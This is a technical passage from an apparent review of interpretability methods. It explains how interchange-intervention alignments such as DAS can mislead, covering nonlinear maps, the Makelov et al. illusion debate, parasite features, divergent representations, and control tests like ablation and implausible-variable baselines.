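With the orthogonal map, the right algorithm scores clearly higher than the wrong one in both networks, although the wrong one still beats the do-nothing score of 50%. When the map is a reversible network, held-out IIA no longer identifies the algorithm the researchers built in. This is strange because the And-Or-And network's two variables don't determine q. If p and r are both false, both variables are false whether or not q is true. To align q, the map must recover it from other differences in the activations, which the And-Or-And network was not trained to use in this way.

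The orthogonal map's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because training had placed the variables in separate neurons, which guaranteed that a linear method could find them. In an ordinary network, nobody knows beforehand whether the variables are stored this way.

### Language models that can't do the task

The same thing happens in larger networks. Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers tested versions with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The variable was again whether the giver is the person named first. Only the two largest models learned the task.

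All four model sizes reached near-perfect IIA with random weights. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models could also be aligned, though less accurately than their random versions. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the details of a sentence harder for the map to recover.

These models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, since they can't solve the task. IIA can still be high because it scores only the answers after a swap. When the base and source differ, the swap can produce a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, and a flexible map can attach the desired answer to it. The network is forced to give its ordinary answer only when the base and source are the same input. An IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map supplies part of the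 computation. The researchers found that even with linear maps, IIA sometimes exceeds the model's accuracy, so these maps may also "learn the task".

When one of these maps was trained on the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. One pass through the million interventions takes about 3,900 steps with batches of 256, so someone who stopped after one pass would have concluded that the random model couldn't be aligned. A random-network control is reassuring only if its map has trained for long enough, which for flexible maps can mean training through a plateau much like the one in grokking.

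As described earlier, testing on new names broke the nonlinear alignment with the random model but not with the trained model. The paper's discussion presents this as a general failure of the map to transfer, although the appendix shows that only the random model's alignment failed. The researchers report this test only for the largest model, so it is unknown whether alignments with the small trained models, which can't do the task, would fail too.

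### IIA across training checkpoints

The researchers also applied maps of different complexity to the 410-million-parameter model at checkpoints throughout training. The model began to do the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint they tested, including the one with random weights, so its scores did not show when the model learned the task.

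Results for simpler maps depended more on how long the model had been trained. A four-layer map did almost as well as the eight-layer one but dipped at step 1,000. At that point the model may have been predicting words mostly from their overall frequency, so its activations would have carried little usable information about the sentence. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

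IIA can therefore change across checkpoints because the network has begun to compute the variable, or because the variable has become simple enough for the chosen map to find. We can't tell which from a single curve. Comparing curves for maps of increasing complexity at least shows whether the required complexity falls as the network learns, as it did here and during training on hierarchical equality.

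These checkpoint results came from sentences with familiar names. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests with separate names, which would show whether the eight-layer map starts to generalise around the time the model learns the task.

The results also varied among five copies of the model trained from different seeds. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers could not align it even using a complex map, probably because they had not tuned the map's training enough. A low score with a nonlinear map is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent.

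### Restricting the map in advance

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the results above, trained networks were much easier to distinguish from random ones with linear maps. The justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) state this hypothesis precisely using the theory of causal abstraction, so a researcher can say exactly what the restriction assumes.

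The objection is that the hypothesis may be false for the variable in question. For example, researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and networks that learn modular addition also form circles. These are weaker counterexamples because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation with k = 2 can find.

The task with p, q and r shows how hard it can be to choose between a linear and a nonlinear map. In a network trained in the ordinary way, linear IIA for And-Or-And in the last two layers rose and then fell during training, while IIA with the reversible network as the map stayed near perfect. The researchers suggest that the trained network stored the variables linearly at first and later switched to a nonlinear code. If so, a linear map would miss variables that were still in use. But the reversible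 network's high score can't confirm this, because similar maps also score above 80% on random networks. The researchers offer no general solution to this dilemma, which gives the paper its title. They recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect a linear code.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem for decades. On an early account, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. Critics replied that if any mapping is allowed, far too many systems count as implementing far too many computations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect these triviality arguments to neural networks and ask which mappings should be allowed.

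One of their examples can be restated as a circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit stores L, which is true if w = x, and F, the final answer, which it outputs. Changing L alone has no effect on the output. Replacing F with a new variable R, which is true if L and F agree, is an invertible change of variables. R is true exactly when y = z, so the circuit now appears to hold both equality relations.

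Suppose both relations are true, so F is true. If we then set L to false and keep R true, translating back to the original circuit makes F false, because L and F must still agree. The output flips, as the algorithm with both relations predicts, even though L had no influence in the original circuit. It flips because the change of variables alters F whenever L changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the two circuits as legitimate translations of each other. They also warn that looser limits on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

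### Reporting accuracy against complexity

A researcher can plot held-out IIA against the map's complexity instead of fixing one kind of map. Researchers had the same debate about probes some years earlier. A complex probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations, while a simple probe may miss information that the network contains. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists four remedies from that debate and concludes that none settled it.

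- **Control tasks**, covered earlier, measure how well the probe fits arbitrary labels.
- **Trade-off curves** report the best accuracy at each level of complexity, so that readers don't depend on the researcher's choice of one probe.
- **Description length** measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and counts the cost of learning the probe.
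- **Unsupervised probes** look for structure in the activations without using the labels, so they can't fit the labels directly.

Three of these carry over to alignment maps fairly easily. Removing the labels is harder, because DAS needs counterfactual labels for its training.

Description length is attractive for small experiments because it favours maps that learn from few pairs. The researcher trains the map on a small block of pairs, measures its loss on the next block, adds that block to the training data, and repeats. With two equally common answers, guessing gives a loss of one bit per pair. Suppose one map predicts almost perfectly after 500 of 10,000 pairs, while another needs 8,000. Their description lengths would be roughly 500 and 8,000 bits, even if both finish with a held-out IIA of 100%. Each new block should contain new inputs, or the map could lower its loss by memorising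 the old ones.

No single number measures a map's complexity. For a reversible network, the number of layers, their hidden size and the intervention size k all affect the score. The ranking of two algorithms can also depend on the map. In the ordinarily trained network for the task with p, q and r, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And with linear maps, particularly in later layers. With one-layer reversible networks, And-Or-And was near perfect even at a hidden size of four, but And-Or was not perfect in the second layer at any hidden size. With ten-layer reversible networks, both were almost perfect everywhere. Plotting scores against map complexity shows this disagreement but doesn't establish which part of the curve to trust.

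A curve of held-out score against map complexity is most clearly useful for comparing networks. If a trained network reaches 95% with a linear map, and a random network of the same shape needs a map with eight nonlinear layers to do so, training has made the variable much easier to find and swap. This is evidence about what the network learned, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the variable in its ordinary runs.

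### Asking for stronger generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about which mappings are admissible are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The experiment with separate names supports this, because its held-out scores separated the trained model from the random one even with a nonlinear map.

This reply is weaker for hierarchical equality, where a random network still scored over 80% on new test objects. The two tasks probably differ in what the map had to learn. A random language model gives each name an arbitrary code, so learning to handle "Juana" and "Kristi" gives no reason to expect the map to work for other names. In hierarchical equality, the same comparison rule applies to all the random vectors, and a map can learn it from a million examples. Testing on new inputs therefore detects a map that has memorised its entries but may miss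 one that has learned the task itself.

The held-out set should therefore contain cases where any rule the map could have learned without the network fails. For hierarchical equality, a researcher could train the network on objects with a wide range of values, train the map on a narrow range, and test it outside that range. A map that compares the objects itself might fail there, while one that relies on the network's own comparison would have a better chance. The researcher should also train and test the same kind of map on a matched random network, using the same split. If the map still scores 80% there, a score of 95% on the trained network is much weaker evidence than it seems.

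## Can a linear alignment pass held-out tests and still misdescribe the network?

Unrestricted nonlinear maps can score well on new inputs by doing part of the computation themselves. A linear map has much less freedom, but it can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's ordinary runs. The resulting spurious alignment can work on every input, including those that neither the network nor the map was trained on.

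### Joining a disconnected direction to a dormant one

A swap along a direction changes the answer only if the source and base differ along that direction and moving along it affects the output. Both conditions hold if the network uses the direction to carry a variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a mixture of two unrelated directions can also meet both conditions. One direction separates the inputs by the variable's value but is causally disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but has about the same value on every ordinary input.

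An example needs only two activations in one layer. The first is 1 when the variable is true and −1 when it is false, but its outgoing weight is zero. The second is 0 on every input. A separate route bypasses this layer and contributes 0.5 to the output when the variable is true and −0.5 when it is false. The network answers "true" if this contribution plus the second activation is above zero.

Suppose the variable is false in the base and true in the source, so the activations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

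| What the swap copies | New activations | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | −0.5 | false |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | false |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | −0.5 | false |
| The diagonal between them | (0, 1) | 0.5 | true |

The difference between source and base is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that projection to the base gives (0, 1), which sets the dormant activation to 1. With the base and source reversed, the result is (0, −1) and the answer changes to "false". If both inputs have the same value, the swap changes nothing. The diagonal therefore has an IIA of 100%, although this layer plays no part in the network's ordinary answers.

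The overfitted rotation in the three-activation example also used a diagonal, but the unused activation there varied at random, so the swap failed on many new pairs. Here the unused activation follows the variable on every input, so a held-out test can't detect the problem.

The diagonal is also the most effective mixture. Swapping along a direction at an angle θ from the first axis moves the second activation by 2 sin θ cos θ, which peaks at 1 when θ is 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove the general result.

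### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, a task in which the model finds the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

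Layer 8 also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately and contributes little to this task. It has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its activation dimensions, or three-quarters, are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect anything later in the network.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction inside the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The "shift" column shows the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A shift above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

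| Swap | Shift | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps have large effects. The learned direction there is also close to the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

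Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that the swap doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. But the learned direction changed only 4.2% of answers, so this experiment shows an effect on the model's confidence, not a high IIA on held-out data.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

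Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real properties of distributed representations, and argue that the proposed test would also rule out directions everyone considers correct.

The main example is a toy network from the original paper. It takes a number x, stores it as (x, 0, x), and applies output weights of 0, 2 and 1, so its output is x. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because its value is always 0. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 5.

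The reply then applies the test to the third unit. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that the output weights map to zero, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is a fifth of the full change. By this calculation, the test rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider plainly correct.

However, the calculation depends on the remainder's length, which is only about 0.45, while a swap along a line uses a direction of length one. Rescaling the remainder to length one gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), which raises the output all the way to 5, so the third unit passes. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, which claims that rescaling would make the problem worse. The diagonal also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects that output leaves the same remainder after rescaling.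 This toy network is too small to show whether the test can distinguish good directions from bad ones.

The more general geometric argument holds without that example. Ordinary inputs make the activations vary in certain directions, and these need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the alignment is spurious.

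Wu and colleagues offer another description of the toy network, in which it computes x − x + x in rotated coordinates. The diagonal holds one copy of x, the direction perpendicular to it cancels that copy, and the third unit holds another. Swapping the diagonal replaces only the first copy, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the diagonal does carry x, and the network has several correct abstractions.

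Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they doubt the second for language models because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then need its own pair of cancelling copies. In a real model, the rotation that reveals the copies would also have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

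The reply also objects that an IIA of about 4% is negligible for a model with 91.6% accuracy on the task, and that the shift measure can be large even when no answer changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups agree on the measurements. Makelov and colleagues defend the shift measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with shifts of 50% each could together reverse the answer.

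The other objection concerns an experiment on factual recall that trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The swap could make GPT-2 XL give the other location, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction had only one pair to fit, and that the experiment tested only the hypothesis "return the source's answer". The criticism is fair, and the experiment provides little evidence about alignments trained on many pairs.

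Researchers still dispute whether a direction carries a variable if it influences the output only under intervention. The two sides overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. The diagonal is a legitimate finding about how the network responds to interventions, but it is poor evidence that the network uses the variable at that location in its ordinary runs, because two copies that cancel contribute nothing to the answer in those runs.

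### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader class of spurious alignments, which they call parasite features, where the directions need not be disconnected or dormant. A discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction changes the output. The network may use both, but for unrelated purposes. An alignment map that links them makes it look as if the property controls the output.

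Their first example is a hypothesised algorithm that chooses a verb's number from the gender of its subject. It gives "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". A language model that handles English well doesn't follow this rule, but it probably has a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely.

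A linear map can join such directions more effectively than a rotation can. When the researcher swaps one coordinate, the new activation vector is

h_new = h_b + w (r · (h_s − h_b))

where r is the direction along which the swap reads the difference between source and base, and w is the direction in which it writes the change. In DAS, r and w are the same unit vector. An invertible linear map allows them to differ, provided that r · w = 1.

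For example, let the first coordinate be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let the second be −2 for both, because both subjects are singular. Suppose the model produces a plural verb when the second coordinate is above zero. With a man as the base and a woman as the source, the source minus the base is (2, 0). A rotation can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, as in the earlier example, so it reaches at most −1 and the verb stays singular. A linear map can read along (1, 0) and write along (1, 1.5). It adds (2, 3) to the base, which gives (1, 1) and a plural verb.

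Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection under three conditions:

- **Steering.** Moving far enough one way along some direction always gives one output, and moving far enough the other way gives the other.
- **Discrimination.** Some direction separates the two classes of input with a clear gap between them.
- **Separation.** Ordinary activations are far enough from the steering thresholds, compared with the spread within each class along the discriminative direction. Otherwise, a swap between two inputs of the same class could change the output by accident.

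The two directions must not be parallel, but they can be perpendicular and concern unrelated concepts. The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. The gender example doesn't meet that requirement, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not a strict case of the theorem. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

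Their experiments use a map called rotation+linear, which rotates the whole activation vector, applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of the two. They describe this as only slightly more expressive than a rotation. But for swaps of one coordinate, it is as flexible as any invertible linear map, because the swap depends only on the directions r and w, and any two directions lie in some plane. In a layer of 4,096 activations, the number of free parameters rises from 4,095 to 8,190, which is still far fewer than in a large nonlinear map.

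### High held-out scores for gender and for the carry

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on the billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained the map at the last token of the subject and measured how much each swap raised the odds of the predicted verb form on held-out sentences. The rotation+linear map had strong effects across layers and worked best at layer 4. Rotations also had some effect, but it was less consistent.

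Nobody would propose this rule as an explanation of English grammar, so the result is harmless by itself. The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so they write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. *MIB* had proposed the carry as a variable that language models might also compute. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to align the carry.

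In Sutter and colleagues' example, the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none. Removing the carry from the base should change its answer from 91 to 81. The rotation+linear map succeeded at this kind of change on held-out sums, with the best result at layer 20. From that score alone, a reader might conclude that the rotation had been too restrictive and that the larger map had found the real carry.

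Testing on new vocabulary doesn't prevent the problem either. In a third task, Llama reads sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judges whether the sentiment is positive. The map learned to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the answer. The 400 test pairs used nouns and adjectives absent from the 600 training pairs, but swaps between topics still raised the odds of the intended answer over the other by a factor of about 37 on average. New food words lie on the same side of the discriminative direction as the old ones, so even strictly separating training and test words doesn't remove the spurious connection.

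### Implausible variables as controls

The gender and topic tasks suggest a useful control, which is to train the same kind of map on a variable that the network almost certainly doesn't use in the proposed way. Sutter and colleagues did this for addition. They kept the carry as the input property but changed its effect, so that the swap had to add or remove a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10.

For example, when n = 3, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible addition algorithm works this way, yet the map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every n. Its success with n = 10 is very weak evidence that the network uses the ordinary carry, because the same procedure also succeeds with nine effects that carrying doesn't have.

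This control is more demanding than shuffled labels because the implausible rule is as regular as the real one. As with the earlier controls, both maps need the same training set-up. If only the real variable succeeds on new inputs, the result supports that variable but can't rule out every spurious connection. If both succeed, the score doesn't distinguish them, so it can't show whether the real variable is present.

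### Mapping the outputs over a plane

Sutter and colleagues plotted the model's outputs across the plane that the rotation+linear map selects. They placed points evenly over the plane, moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each one, and recorded how the output changed. They also plotted the prompts' ordinary positions.

On the map for the carry, prompts with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal. The outputs changed along the other diagonal, rising by 10 on one side and falling by 10 on the other. Both groups lay in the middle, where the outputs did not change. The map for gender and verb number had the same layout. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, prompts with singular subjects and prompts with plural subjects each lay in the region that produced their own verb form.

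The layout implies a simpler test, which is to swap both coordinates in the plane. If prompts with a carry and prompts without one both lie where the output doesn't change, moving a prompt from one group's position to the other's should have no effect. Swapping both coordinates should therefore leave the answer unchanged, even though swapping one changes it. This happened in the two-activation example, where copying the diagonal changed the answer and copying both activations did not.

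The output map covers only one plane at one layer, and the linear transformation can stretch that plane, so a right angle in the plot needn't be a right angle in the original activations. Cancelling copies could also produce this layout, as Wu and colleagues would probably point out. Sutter and colleagues don't fully define when two directions are causally unrelated, but they offer conditions that should usually be sufficient, such as the concepts having no causal connection in the training data. Gender and verb number clearly meet this condition, but it is harder to judge whether the carry and the sum it helps to produce do.

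### Removing the subspace

Interchange interventions test whether changing a subspace is sufficient to change the answer. Ablation tests whether the subspace is necessary by removing it and measuring ordinary accuracy. When Sutter and colleagues removed the whole plane found for the carry at layer 20, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes in ten trials gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points.

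If the model depended on this plane for the carry, the drop should have been much larger. With uniformly random ones digits, 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs produce a carry, so a model that treated every missing carry as zero would get about 45% of sums wrong. The error rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy was below the random average by about two and a half times the random spread, so the plane may have a small role, but it isn't necessary for most sums.

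Ablation can miss a variable that the network uses, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one and the network may store a second copy of the variable elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the small drop as strong but not conclusive evidence. As a positive control in a small addition network, the researcher could remove a subspace already known to carry the finished sum. If accuracy barely falls there either, ablation isn't a good test of necessity for that network.

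Ablation can also make an unused direction look necessary. In the two-activation example, removing only the diagonal turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The total is then zero in both cases, so the network can't distinguish them. Removing both activations leaves totals of −0.5 and 0.5, and all answers stay correct. The researcher should therefore ablate the whole plane as well as the swapped direction, and compare each with random subspaces of the same size.

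Ablation doesn't work for the gender rule, because the model never followed that rule in its ordinary runs and has no accuracy to lose.

### Activations that the network does not normally produce

A swap can also mislead by creating activations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these divergent representations and shows that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that every shape has some swap of this kind that lands outside it, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

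The researchers then compared ordinary and altered activations for three methods, including Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the ordinary ones than two ordinary samples were from each other. The methods can still be valid, because this divergence isn't always harmful.

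A change is harmless to a claim about the final answer if it has no effect on later layers. It can also be harmless if it stays within the same decision region. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, changing that coordinate from 2 to 3 makes no difference. But the same change may matter to a claim about an intermediate layer, so a researcher has to specify the claim before judging whether the change is harmful.

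An intervention is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. The paper gives an example with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero, and to class B otherwise. The intervention adds the difference between the two class averages to an input from class B.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
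|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First example of class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same example after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The answer changes to A as predicted, but only because of unit 3, which no ordinary input of either class activates. The experiment therefore does not show how the network normally recognises class A.

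Such a change can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extension of the example, a context signal can push the network towards a third answer, C. Normally the network outputs C only when the signal exceeds 1, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. Tests with signals below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect, but a signal of 0.9 would produce an unexpected C.

### Keeping swaps close to ordinary activations

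The same researchers try to reduce the divergence by adding an auxiliary loss to the training objective. They find ordinary inputs that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average their activations. The loss penalises the swapped activation vector for being far from that average or pointing in a different direction. If the swap removes the carry from 27 + 64, one such input is 20 + 61, which has the same ones digit in its answer, the same sum of tens digits and no carry.

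Some interventions have no matching ordinary input. Adding a carry to 25 + 34 should change 59 to 69, but no ordinary sum both carries from the ones column and ends in 9, since two digits can't add up to 19. Averages can also be misleading. In the three-unit example, the average of the two class A activation vectors has a total of zero, which the network assigns to class B. Training a map to stay close to this average could pull it towards the wrong answer.

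On the price task used to test Boundless DAS, a small weight on the auxiliary loss reduced divergence without lowering IIA. The researchers then tested a version of this loss that applies only to the learned subspaces and can replace the usual DAS loss. Their synthetic data had sixteen dimensions of noise and ten classes, one for each combination of a two-valued feature and a five-valued feature.

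| Training loss | Distance from ordinary activations | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Auxiliary loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The IIAs are almost the same, but the auxiliary loss cut the distance by more than three-quarters. To see whether this mattered, the researchers divided the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one. They trained a network and an alignment on each group, then tested the alignment on the other. The auxiliary loss improved results on the unfamiliar classes. Across 30 results, distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group, and larger distances predicted lower IIA.

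This evidence supports measuring distance, but it comes only from simple synthetic tasks. The researchers warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Parasite features are especially hard to detect by distance. Their steering direction may vary in ordinary runs, so a swap can produce a vector close to the network's usual activations, but for different inputs. Comparing the swapped vector with activations from matched inputs, such as 20 + 61 in the carry example, is therefore more informative than comparing it with all ordinary activations.

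### Choosing a further test

Transfer to another task can help where distance doesn't, provided the task depends on the same variable in a different way. Suppose a researcher claims that a subspace carries the subject's number. Swapping its value from singular to plural should change "is" to "are" and, in a suitable sentence, a later "it" to "they". We wouldn't expect a map that only connects some property to verb forms to affect the pronoun. If the pronoun doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the network might store number separately for verbs and pronouns.

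The tests address different failures, and each can give the wrong impression.

| Possible failure | Test that could expose it | Why the test may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A disconnected direction joined to a dormant one | Swap the whole layer, and repeat the learned swap without its disconnected part | A faithful direction can have a disconnected part, and a whole-layer swap may replace other variables |
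| A discriminative direction joined to an unrelated steering direction | Train the same map on an implausible variable, and ablate the whole plane | The real variable may exist even if the control succeeds, and other components may compensate for ablation |
| A pathway that is silent in ordinary runs | Measure distance from matched ordinary activations, and check for units that become active only after the swap | Harmless changes can be large, and harmful ones can be small |
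| Side effects in other contexts | Repeat the swap in new contexts and on tasks that use the same variable | The network may use separate copies for different tasks |
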